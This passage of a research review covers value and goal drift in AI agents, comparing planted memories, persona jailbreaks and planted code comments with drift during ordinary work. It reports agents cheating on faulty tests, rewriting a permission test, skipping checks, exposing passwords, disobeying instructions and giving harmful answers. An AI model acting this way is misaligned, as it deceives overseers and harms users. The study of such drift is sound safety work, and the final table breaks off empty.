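Shao and colleagues also followed a simulated customer-service agent through 100 conversations and tested it after every ten. It seemed stable until it suddenly collapsed at the 60th. According to the logs, the agent had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund request, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. This was a single simulated history with only ten test questions at each checkpoint, but it shows how one incident can set off a sudden change.

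In a related experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven models 40 short histories in which one kind of action had always earned good feedback. Several leading models repeated the action in more than 60% of the cases, even where it harmed the user or the business. None did so without the histories. Shao and colleagues present this as a form of self-evolution, but they wrote the histories by hand, so the result is better evidence about seeded memories than about natural drift.

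The best controlled evidence on gradual change comes from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, who call the problem temporal memory contamination. They used the Enron mailbox and simulations of a medical practice and a university registrar's office, and tested eight memory designs. Agents with memory committed more violations than the same agents without it, and the difference grew as harmless records accumulated.

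Many of these failures involve no change in what the agent favours. In one example, the agent processed two authorised emails about severance payments, one of £15,000 and one of £25,000, and summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that neither email supported.

Other failures look more like habits. One coding assistant wrote itself a note on how to run a routine health check, and when it followed the note in a later session, it exposed passwords. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that weeks of routine work with configuration files had made such access seem normal, and that the growing volume of memory had diluted the cues that might have led the agent to hide the passwords.

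Shuffling the records made little difference, which suggests that the content of an agent's history mattered more than its order. That helps testers, who can't try every order. But the incoming messages were prepared in advance, so the agent's mistakes had little chance to change what happened next. Path dependence could be stronger in an office where people react to the agent's replies.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues used two sets of test requests. One was a random sample of harmless requests. The other contained requests that had caused a violation with at least one memory design in a pilot run. Violation rates trended upward in both sets but were much lower in the random sample. The rates from the second set therefore can't be used to estimate how often violations happen in practice.

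### How ordinary and misleading memories compare

The highest rate for slanted memories in the tool-drift study is 83%, and the highest for permission notes in *The Memory Trap* is 81%. The two-point difference does not measure how much an adversary adds, because Dabas and colleagues count the share of critical settings that get worse, while Liang and colleagues count the share of episodes with an unsafe action. An agent that worsens one setting out of four in every call would score 25% on the first measure, but 100% on a measure that counted any call with a worsened setting. The two studies also have no models in common.

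Different baselines also make the models' increases hard to compare. Qwen3-32B carried out 62% of the harmful browser tasks without memories, so its rate could rise by at most 38 points, while Sonnet 4.6 started near zero and could rise by almost 100.

Each effect can still be compared with its own baseline. Slanted personal memories added 33 to 78 points in the tool-drift study, and misleading entries added 35 to 42 points on the first-round questions in *MemEvoBench*. A single note from a harmless chore added 79 points for Sonnet 4.6 on everyday tasks, 57 for Opus 4.7 and 4 for Fable 5. So for some models, the effect of an ordinary note can nearly match or exceed that of a set of memories that researchers refined to do damage.

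This counts against the idea that natural drift is always small or slow. The note moved Sonnet 4.6 by about 7 log-odds units, more than twice the typical total for a thousand correlated pushes in the earlier accumulation example. A condensed instruction in the agent's own words can immediately cause a shift that would take months under the model of weak pushes.

Liang and colleagues chose every later task so that the note would mislead the agent, and they say that their experiments do not measure how often this happens in deployment. This is an important limit on the comparison, because the test is not ordinary even though the memory is, much as with the neighbouring video frames in the image experiments. An agent with the same note could work for months without handling a payment run that needed further checking.

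These results are consistent with the ceiling argument, since an adversary could plant the same note, but they show how easily a tester could set the ceiling too low. A tester who planted raw transcripts of the ten harmless repair sessions in Sonnet 5's memory would have found that the agent hid the fault in 0.8% of cases, slightly less often than with no memory. With the notes it wrote itself about such sessions, it hid the fault in 82% of cases.

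There is less evidence on whether the models most affected by misleading memories are also the most affected by ordinary ones. Four models appear both in *MemEvoBench* and in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. Their first-round failure rates on misleading questions ranged from 77% to 89%, but their increases on BrowserART after harmless work were all 13 or 14 points. These increases vary too little to test whether the failure rates predict them.

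*Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two more directly by testing six models with both kinds of memory. One set contains honest users' beliefs and habits, which are true but irrelevant to the task. The other contains an innocent-looking background, such as a hobby or a research project, that an attacker has planted to make a later harmful request seem legitimate. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, over the same model without memory when the agent used OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's computer.

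| Model | Planted memories: harmful requests granted | Honest memories: sycophantic answers | Honest memories: worse tool settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26.0 | 33.0 | 11.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0 | 22.5 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.1 | 57.5 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.3 | 8.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.5 | 22.5 | 37.2 |

The rank correlation between the first two columns is about 0.55, but it drops to 0.14 with another memory system, A-Mem. The rank correlation between the first and third columns is 0.09. With six models, none of these values is distinguishable from zero. Gemini 3 Pro is the clearest exception to a common ranking, because it changed least under planted memories and second most on tool settings in all four memory systems that Zhang and colleagues tried.

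This is weak evidence against using a model's rank on one test to predict its rank on the other, because the tests differ in their outcomes as well as their memories. The tool-setting scenarios also come from Dabas and colleagues, who refined them for maximum effect, so these memories are honest but not typical. A better experiment would keep the model, tasks and outcome the same, and compare notes that agents wrote during ordinary work with the worst notes an experimenter could find.

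### What kind of change the memories cause

All these effects can persist, because an agent can retrieve the same memories in later sessions, but not all of them are changes in values. Some of the failures in *MemEvoBench* come from false beliefs. An agent that recommends coffee for headaches after reading several success stories may care about the user's health as much as before.

The tool drift seems to happen because the model treats remarks about the user's private life as instructions about work. In Llama-3.3-70B, Dabas and colleagues found that slanted memories shifted the model's internal activity in the same direction as explicit instructions to be hasty or frugal. When they shifted the activity in the opposite direction, the model returned to the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. The sycophancy results also fit this explanation, since a request for kindness after a failed exam later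 softened the agent's judgement of unrelated work.

Permission notes change behaviour beyond the user's preference. The users in *The Memory Trap* asked the agent to stop interrupting them, but it also skipped checks that would not have interrupted anyone. In another version, the user said only "you should prioritize speed here". A judge classified 77% to 99% of each Claude model's resulting notes as standing goals, and these notes raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions to between 51% and 72%. If an agent puts speed ahead of safety on unrelated tasks, its choices favour something different than before, even if the change depends on one line of text. Ignorance also doesn't explain all the cheating, since in one case Opus 4.7 noticed that a permission check was faulty and still rewrote the test to accept it.

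Zhao and colleagues attribute their results to a bias towards acting, which arises because successful tasks leave records of how to proceed but few of when to stop. They tested this by adding memories from harmful tasks. Memories of refusing kept the rate of harmful actions down but also made the agents fail more harmless tasks. Memories of carrying out harmful requests raised the rate further. Shao and colleagues' coding agent began refusing less often, which fits the same pattern because its memories were summaries of how to solve programming problems. Their refund agent is closer to having acquired a new goal, since it gave money away to earn good ratings.

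These differences affect what a seeded test can predict. Seeding the accounts assistant's memory with notes about an owner's impatience would test whether it misapplies preferences, but might reveal little about a bias towards acting. That bias could grow from a hundred records of successful payments in which the owner never expressed a preference.

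## Beliefs and persona under persuasion and in ordinary conversation

Geng and colleagues examined the same four language models after another model had tried to persuade them and after they had only read a text. The results provide a small test of two claims, that induced change sets an upper limit on natural change and that models that show more induced change also show more natural change. A separate study of models' internal activity is relevant to the third claim, that the two kinds of change share a cause.

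### The same models after persuasion and after reading

The models answer the same questions before and after one of four tasks. In the persuasion task, another model spends ten rounds trying to change the tested model's position using one of five techniques: facts, moral values, social norms, empathy, or the support of respected figures. In the debate task, the two models argue opposite sides and may use any argument. In the reading task, the tested model summarises one of 14 political books and speeches, cut off at 80,000 words. In the research task, it looks up the same works on the web and writes a report.

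A stated belief is a choice between two opposed statements, such as supporting or opposing stricter immigration controls. To measure behaviour, the researchers give the model a decision, such as whether to approve or deny a traveller whose documents are missing when it works at a border checkpoint. A second model then judges which position the decision implies. The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, followed by the percentage for behaviour.

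| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
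| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

Research changed stated beliefs less than reading did, probably because research agents keep short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books. Behaviour changed by about the same amount after both tasks. After research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated beliefs but 9.9% of its decisions.

Some of that 9.9% may come from having a long text in context rather than from its politics, because the baseline is the model's answer before the task. The same problem arose in *MemEvoBench* and the tool-drift experiments, and *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) confirms that it matters for persuasion too, since neutral earlier context also changed how agents behaved. But the reading effect isn't all noise, because stated beliefs moved consistently in the political direction of the text.

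### A worked test of the ceiling and the ranking

In all four models that did both the persuasion and the reading tasks, persuasion changed more stated beliefs and more behaviour than reading did. This would have to be the case if the effect of persuasion were an upper limit on the effect of reading. The margin ranges from 59 points for GPT-5's stated beliefs to less than 4 for GPT-OSS-120B's behaviour.

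To test the ranking, we number the models from 1 (changed most) to 4 (changed least) in each setting and let d be the difference between a model's two ranks.

| Model | Beliefs: persuasion rank | Beliefs: reading rank | d² | Behaviour: persuasion rank | Behaviour: reading rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
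| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum | | | 6 | | | 10 |

With n models and no ties, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

For n = 4 the denominator is 60, so the correlation is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4 for stated beliefs and 1 − 60/60 = 0 for behaviour. A value of 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order under persuasion and reading, and 0 that one ranking gives no information about the other.

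Four models are far too few to draw a conclusion from. By chance alone, 9 of their 24 possible orderings would give a correlation of 0.4 or more, and one would give a perfect match. A correlation of 0.4 would need about 25 models to pass the usual 5% significance test. The result also depends on the technique. Replacing facts with one of the other four techniques gives correlations with reading between −0.2 and 0.4 for stated beliefs, and between 0 and 0.8 for behaviour.

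The persuasion tests also used moral and safety questions, while the reading tests used 51 political topics, and a model could hold firm views on the former and weaker ones on the latter. Geng and colleagues report that Claude often refused the safety questions, which made it harder to persuade and helped it persuade its opponent. Its low persuasion score may reflect training on dangerous requests more than a general resistance to argument. Each model argued with a partner from another family, so a high score can result from an easily persuaded model or a persuasive partner.

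Susceptibility to persuasion is a less reliable upper limit on drift from reading than the main table suggests, because the table reports averages. Three of the conservative books each changed more of Claude's stated beliefs than any persuasion technique did on average. Roger Scruton's *Conservatism* changed 43.2%, Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind* 41.2% and Michael Oakeshott's *On Being Conservative* 33.3%, compared with 29.3% for empathy, the most effective technique. These books had a larger effect even though a persuader could tailor its argument to each question, while the same book was used for all 51 topics. Appeals to respected figures changed only 15.1%, less than the reading average. For GPT-5, even the most effective book changed only 31.4% of stated beliefs, about half as many as the least effective technique.

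These exceptions are consistent with the inequality behind the ceiling argument. Geng and colleagues describe their persuasion as non-adversarial, since the persuader is not trying to deceive or exploit the model, and nobody searched for the most effective argument. An adversary could also have Claude read Scruton. Still, given the book results, a tester who treated the persuasion score as a worst case would have set Claude's ceiling too low.

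### Longer conversations and longer texts

Geng and colleagues used facts and empathy to try to persuade GPT-5 and Claude, and varied the length of the conversation from two to ten rounds. Stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, but behaviour kept changing in later ones. A two-round test would therefore have captured nearly all of the change in stated beliefs but underestimated the change in behaviour.

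The reading experiments used passages of about 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. Longer conservative texts generally had more effect, while progressive texts either changed an answer early or did not change it. One likely reason is that the models started out leaning progressive, so conservative texts had more answers to change. Averaged over the individual books, Claude changed 27.5% of its stated beliefs after conservative texts and 9.3% after progressive ones. How far a model drifts therefore depends on its initial views as well as on how easily they change.

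The individual arguments in a book seem to matter less than one might expect. In a smaller test with ten political topics, Geng and colleagues blanked out between 10 and 200 of the sentences most closely related to each topic. Complete conservative texts changed 90% of Grok 4's answers, and the same texts with those sentences missing changed 83% to 90%. They conclude that the general framing of the text causes much of the shift. If so, searching for the single most damaging statement may be the wrong way to run a worst-case test.

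Reading ability may also affect which models drift. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed little after reading, which Geng and colleagues attribute to the models' limited ability to learn from long contexts. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Geng, adds that more capable models often shifted more, perhaps because they absorb context more deeply. A model can therefore look stable only because it makes poor use of what it reads, and start to drift when its developer improves its memory.

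All these measurements took place immediately after the task, so they show drift only to the extent that the text, or something derived from it, stays in the agent's memory.

### How researchers find a direction inside a model

Each layer of a language model represents every token it processes as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which researchers can treat as a point in space. To find out how a model represents a trait, they average the activations over answers that show the trait, do the same for answers that don't, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction in that space.

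Suppose a layer had only two numbers, which averaged (5, 2) in ordinary answers and (1, 2) in role-play. The direction from role-play to ordinary answers would be (4, 0). An answer at (4, 7) would be closer to the ordinary end than one at (2, 7), whatever their second numbers were. An answer's position along a direction is called its projection. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) uses this method to show people how six traits change during a chat. The method can calculate the scores before the model starts to reply.

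In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the helpful character that chatbots adopt by default. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three models whose weights anyone can download. They told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role. They also collected each model's ordinary answers to the same questions. The Assistant Axis runs from the average of the roles to the average of the ordinary answers.

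This direction also appeared without the subtraction. When the researchers looked for the main way the roles differed from each other, without specifying which end was the assistant, they found nearly the same direction in all three models. Reviewers and consultants were at one end, ghosts and bards were at the other, and the default assistant was close to the extreme.

Lu and colleagues then changed the models' activations. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end of the axis, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo. Movement in that direction therefore makes a model more likely to adopt another persona, but the axis doesn't determine which one. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives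 more harmful answers.

### Therapy and philosophy, coding and writing

Lu and colleagues tested whether models move along this axis without an attack by having other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four topics. The models stayed within the assistant's usual range in coding and writing, but moved well away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. This held for all three models tested and for each of the three models that played the users.

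Lu and colleagues call this persona drift, but it is not necessarily value drift in the sense of a lasting change. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. The model's position thus depended mostly on what the user had just written, although the earlier conversation had shaped that message.

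In one example, a user told Qwen to play an information broker who arranges insider trading, and it supplied unethical advice. The user then asked ordinary how-to questions, which returned Qwen to the assistant's range. It then refused the next harmful request, for help obtaining a fake passport, in half of the repeated runs. In terms of the accumulation model, routine work pulled Qwen back strongly. An agent with persistent memory might lose some of that protection if it saved notes while out of its usual character and read them in the next session. Lu and colleagues did not test this.

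Models gave harmful answers more often when they were further from the assistant end of the axis. The researchers moved models to different points on the axis by giving them a role and an innocent question, then asked something harmful. The correlation between distance from the assistant end and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. Near the assistant end, harmful answers were very rare.

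### Keeping activity within its normal range

Persona-based attacks exploit the same weakness on purpose. They tell a model to become a character who would comply with a harmful request, such as an extremist who promotes violence. In a sample of 1,100 such prompts, models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of questions without a persona.

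Lu and colleagues devised a defence called activation capping, which acts only when a model leaves its normal range. Let h be the activations at one layer, v the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ the lowest projection allowed. The rule is

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection. If τ is 10 and the projection is 6, the rule adds 4 units in the assistant's direction. If the projection is 12, nothing changes. The researchers set τ near the projection of a typical assistant answer and applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to the persona attacks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

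They then replayed conversations that had gone wrong without such an attack, keeping the user's messages the same. In one, Qwen had told a user with worried relatives that the user was "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, Qwen hedged and did not reinforce the delusion. In another, Qwen had encouraged a user to withdraw from everyone else, and in a third, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to die. The capped models suggested contact with other people, and Llama recognised the signs of suicidal distress.

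Lu and colleagues chose the cap for its effect on attacks, but it also helped in conversations without attacks. This is the best evidence so far that induced and natural change can share an internal cause. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) adds evidence for a shared cause. In models that developers had trained to behave badly, successful persona attacks activated the internal direction associated with the bad character, while direct malicious requests that failed did not.

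However, the evidence is stronger for attacks, where the cap's effect was measured as a rate, than for natural conversations, where it rests on a few replays. The cap could also block both processes even if they have different causes. Attacks must also work in ways the cap does not block, since about 40% of the harmful answers remained.

### Why a shared cause gives neither a ceiling nor a ranking

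Lu and colleagues did not look for the most damaging possible persona or measure how often natural conversations end in harm. Without comparable rates for attacks and natural conversations, we cannot tell whether the effect of attacks bounds the natural effect. Three models are also too few to establish a ranking, particularly because one unit along the axis in Qwen is not the same as one unit in Llama.

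Even with good measurements, ranking models by susceptibility could fail to predict which ones drift most, because models are used for different kinds of conversation. Bounded tasks such as processing invoices keep a model close to its assistant persona, even if persona attacks easily change it. A more resistant model that talks to lonely people every night could drift further.

The axis may also be irrelevant to some kinds of value drift. The permission notes in *The Memory Trap* made agents skip checks on a user's apparent instructions, which is compatible with being a helpful assistant. Nobody has measured where those agents were on the axis. If they never left the assistant's range, capping would not have stopped them, and their resistance to persona attacks would not have predicted the skipped checks.

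### Open-weight models and simulated users

Lu and colleagues point out that none of their models was at the frontier or used extended reasoning. Even within one model, the axis may be less well defined in some languages than in others. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that a similar direction was about half as long in languages with little training data as in well-resourced ones (8.9 against 17.5). Simulated users are another weakness. People checked that the conversations looked natural, but a model playing a person in distress may escalate faster or persist longer than a real person would.

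Evidence from real coding sessions is less reassuring. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions of people working with coding agents. They gave excerpts to various models and then asked them unrelated questions, such as what their favourite programming language was. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they kept to the usual assistant manner. The drift score is how much lower a model scored after an excerpt than after meaningless filler text of the same length. In one representative session, 17 of 23 models had drift scores of at least 0.3. The change appeared early and did not grow as sessions went on.

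The test measures manner and expressed preferences, so a high score doesn't mean that a model has become dangerous. The models also continued transcripts produced by other agents, so the test doesn't show how they would respond to their own work. The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average across all sessions was 0.17 with the main judge and 0.04 when Ding and colleagues combined five judges.

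Ding and colleagues also tested the proposed cause directly. After a coding session, they pushed the activations of Qwen 3 32B, one of the models Lu and colleagues had used, back towards the assistant end of the axis. The projection recovered, but the answers did not become more assistant-like, and their scores fell slightly. This counts against treating the axis as the cause of every change in persona. It doesn't refute the capping results, because Ding and colleagues intervened at a single, earlier layer and measured manner instead of harm.

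Newer models differ widely on the same test. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 dropped by 1.20 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.16 and GPT-6 by 0.01. Results from three older open-weight models are therefore a poor basis for estimating how far a given frontier model will move, or whether the Assistant Axis contributes much to that movement.

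## Agents at work with and without pressure to abandon a goal

An agent can stop pursuing the goal in its instructions while still coming across as a helpful assistant. Researchers call this goal drift. It is not always value drift, because the agent may be acting on values it had from the start or may have lost track of the instruction. But goal-drift tests can compare the same agent on the same work with and without pressure to abandon the goal.

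### A simulated fund manager

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test. An agent manages investments for a fictional firm, Apex Capital, with the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each stock serves one goal at the expense of the other, so every purchase shows which goal the agent is following. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent receives news articles and emails that favour the other goal, though none orders it to switch. Once it starts to shift towards that goal, it also receives articles that praise the change.

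The drift score is the share of the available budget that the agent puts into the right stocks without pressure (φ_b) minus the share it puts into them under pressure (φ_e), or zero if the difference is negative. An agent that invests 90% correctly without pressure and 65% with it scores 0.25. Arike and colleagues averaged the score over 20 such pairs of runs.

When the instructions only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Reminding the agents that this was their only goal removed nearly all of the drift. The study used four models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its first version, *Technical Report* (2025), already describes the environment as too simple to measure drift reliably in a model as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

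A second experiment left out the pressure. The agent's lasting goal was to cut emissions, but it had instructions to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back reliably. The other three models drifted more the longer they had pursued the temporary goal, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters.

These agents had the same reminder that had made them almost immune to hostile emails. A tester who relied on the emails would have given GPT-4o mini a low susceptibility score and missed what it did when nobody was pressuring it.

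Arike and colleagues traced this drift to the agent's record of its own earlier purchases. When they cleared the agent's context at the end of the profit phase but left its portfolio unchanged, drift no longer increased with the length of that phase. Replacing the record with one repeated word, at the same total length, also reduced drift for nearly all models, even though these runs included pressure. The agents apparently continued the pattern in their own records.

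### Continuing a weaker agent's record

*Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the pressure test with newer models in early 2026. It scores the portfolio that the agent holds at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in right stocks − money in wrong stocks) / total budget.

An agent with 70% of its budget in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3. The score depends only on current holdings, so an agent that corrects itself can return to zero.

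GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps of pressure, but seven newer models and variants showed no drift apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had each newer model continue the same drifted GPT-4o-mini run for ten more steps. The instructions still set the original goal, and the pressure continued.

They ran similar tests in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first while reports of deaths and threats of bad publicity pressured it to treat the sickest first. The table shows which models drifted noticeably. "Thinking" variants reason at length before they act.

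| Model | Trading: pressure only | Trading: after taking over | Emergency room: pressure only | Emergency room: after taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | no | no | no | no |
| GPT-5-mini | no | no | no | no |
| Qwen3-235B | no | yes | no | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | yes | yes | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | no | partly | no | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no | partly | no | no |
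| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | no | partly | yes | no |

In both settings, Qwen3-235B withstood direct pressure but drifted after taking over. In one trading run, despite instructions to maximise profits, it wrote of "our commitment to sustainability and renewable energy". In the emergency room, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the thinking version of Claude were less steady under direct pressure but recovered when they took over from GPT-4o-mini. The emergency room experiments had only five runs each, so the exact pattern may not hold up, but it doesn't support ranking models by their resistance to direct pressure.

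Another adversarial test was no better at predicting which models would inherit drift. In this test, a user message told the agent to minimise emissions, contradicting its instructions to maximise profits. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed their original instructions in every run. Qwen3-235B came third, although it was among the models that inherited the most drift.

An agent's own record can have the same effect as another agent's. In one experiment, each model maximised profits for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed its instructions to make reducing emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the thinking version of Claude usually did. In one run it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate" and that it would sell its high-emission stocks.

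### Whether a complete adversary would have found it

This is the clearest case so far of an agent that looks safe under attack but drifts by another route. A defender of worst-case testing can reply that the attack was incomplete, because an adversary who can write anything the agent reads could have planted GPT-4o-mini's record, as the researchers did. The inherited drift is therefore also induced, and it doesn't contradict the ceiling inequality, which requires the adversary's set of histories to include the natural ones.

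The reply is correct, but it is little help to a tester who doesn't already know which histories to include. Before the experiment, few people would have guessed that another agent's investment decisions could move Qwen3-235B further than 30 steps of complaints from stakeholders could. After any such failure, anyone can explain it by adding the missing record to the adversary's set, so a ceiling is informative only if the tester says in advance which histories it covers.

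Companies can also easily foresee when a model will inherit another model's records. A company that changes the model behind its accounts assistant will probably keep the notes folder, so the new model will start with whatever habits the old one recorded. The company could test the new model on those notes before making the change.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how often this would happen. GPT-4o-mini drifted because the researchers had put it under pressure, the pressure continued after the handover, and in the trading test every newer model took over from the same run. None of the newer models produced a comparable record under pressure alone, so this route to drift requires a weaker agent or a rare failure to come first. The older goal-switching experiment is cleaner evidence of drift without an adversary, but its models are now two years old.

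### Coding agents with and without planted comments

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents behave with and without pressure on the same tasks. An agent completes 12 programming jobs in one codebase, in random order. An instruction file tells it which of two conflicting practices to follow. In one experiment, for example, it must keep customers' personal details in the data it passes on, because other systems need them, while in the reverse experiment it must remove them.

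Saebo and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 on three pairs of values: usefulness and privacy, convenience and security, and efficiency and security. They did ten runs per condition. In half of the experiments, the code contained comments against following the instruction, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice about possible fines.

The effect of comments in the code depended heavily on what GPT-5 mini was told to do. It followed an instruction to keep personal details when there were no comments, but broke it almost every time when comments opposed it. When the instruction was to remove personal details, comments in favour of keeping them had almost no effect. GPT-5 mini also began by following an instruction to skip repeated login checks to save time, but when the code contained comments about security, it was breaking that instruction in every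 run by the ninth job.

Saebo and colleagues conclude that these models hold security and privacy more strongly than the opposing values. If so, the comments gave the models a reason to disobey their instructions and act on values they already had, but did not change those values. Grok Code Fast 1 is the more worrying exception, because comments persuaded it to pass on personal details it had been instructed to remove.

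Violations generally became more common as the agents worked through the jobs. In runs with planted comments, each new job also exposed the agent to more argument, so the increase combines the effects of time and pressure. Only the runs without comments isolate the effect of time and so measure natural drift.

Most of those runs showed little or no drift. The main exception was an instruction to write test passwords directly into the code. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke this instruction more often as the work went on, even though nobody argued against it. A second model checked these violations for clear signs of intent and found none. The agents may have become worse at following the instruction rather than changed what they favour.

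The unpressured result is only partly reassuring. An agent that commits no violations in ten runs could still commit them in as many as 26% of runs, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Twelve jobs are also few compared with months of work. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a much longer test, Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. These failures were breakdowns in coherence and had no clear connection with how full the agent's context was. If values can change as abruptly, a dozen short jobs would probably not reveal it.

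In these experiments, planted comments raised violations well above the unpressured rate wherever any violations occurred, as expected if induced drift sets an upper limit on drift without an adversary. Violation rates with comments are a weaker guide to which models drift most without them. Haiku 4.5 rarely broke its instructions without comments, but comments easily led it to do so. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted less overall but broke the password instruction increasingly often without comments.

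### Cheating that begins without a planted example

The agents described so far worked alone or took over from one predecessor. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents worked in teams and could read each other's submissions. Vaid used problems from ImpossibleBench, each with one faulty test that agents could pass only by cheating. Vaid instructed the agents not to bypass tests, and to stop and report the problem if they couldn't finish. Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

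When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents with a shared record of submissions, and planted no cheats in it. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated. In later rounds, 94% of those who could see a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work.

One sentence in the team instructions did influence agents. It said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone who read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not shown it. The sentence accurately described how the system worked, and any company might put something similar in its instructions.

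Other experiments used planted material, so the headline results do not all describe the same kind of drift.

| Result | What Vaid planted |
|---|---|
| 33% cheat in the first round | Nothing |
| 94% cheat after seeing a live teammate's accepted cheat, 4% after seeing only honest work | Nothing |
| One accepted cheat in the record raises cheating from 44% to 96% | The record |
| In networks of 256 agents, 44% with a cheating neighbour cheat, 2% of the rest | One constant cheater and 64 honest agents |
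| 14% cheat after seeing six honest teammates fail, 0% with an empty record | The failing code, but no cheat |

In the networks, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no labels showing what had been accepted. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The 44% figure partly reflects cheating that spread among agents Vaid did not control, but a planted cheater was present from the beginning. The result from failing teammates suggests that some of the cheating would have occurred without the planted cheater.

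Cheating spread among Google DeepMind's agents even though no example of it had been planted. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove, to see how they would collaborate. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and the trick for exploiting it spread through the shared library in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents responded by auditing the work, boycotting it or filing complaints.

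### Planted and spontaneous cheats compared

Vaid's results for GPT-5.6 Luna are the closest match between induced and natural change in any of these experiments. After seeing one accepted cheat, the model cheated in 96% of cases when Vaid had planted the record and in 94% when the record came from live teammates. Both conditions used the same model and task and measured the same outcome, a comparison that most memory studies lack.

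The match depended on using realistic material. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. A tester who had invented the examples would have greatly underestimated the effect of real ones. This is a reason to collect what agents write in ordinary work and plant it in tests.

Even an accurate measure of how often agents copy cheating doesn't show how often they cheat unprompted. Vaid measured both for three models. The last column below, calculated from those figures, gives the chance that at least one of four agents cheats unprompted, if they decide independently.

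| Model | Cheats with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheats with one | At least one of four starts |
|---|---|---|---|
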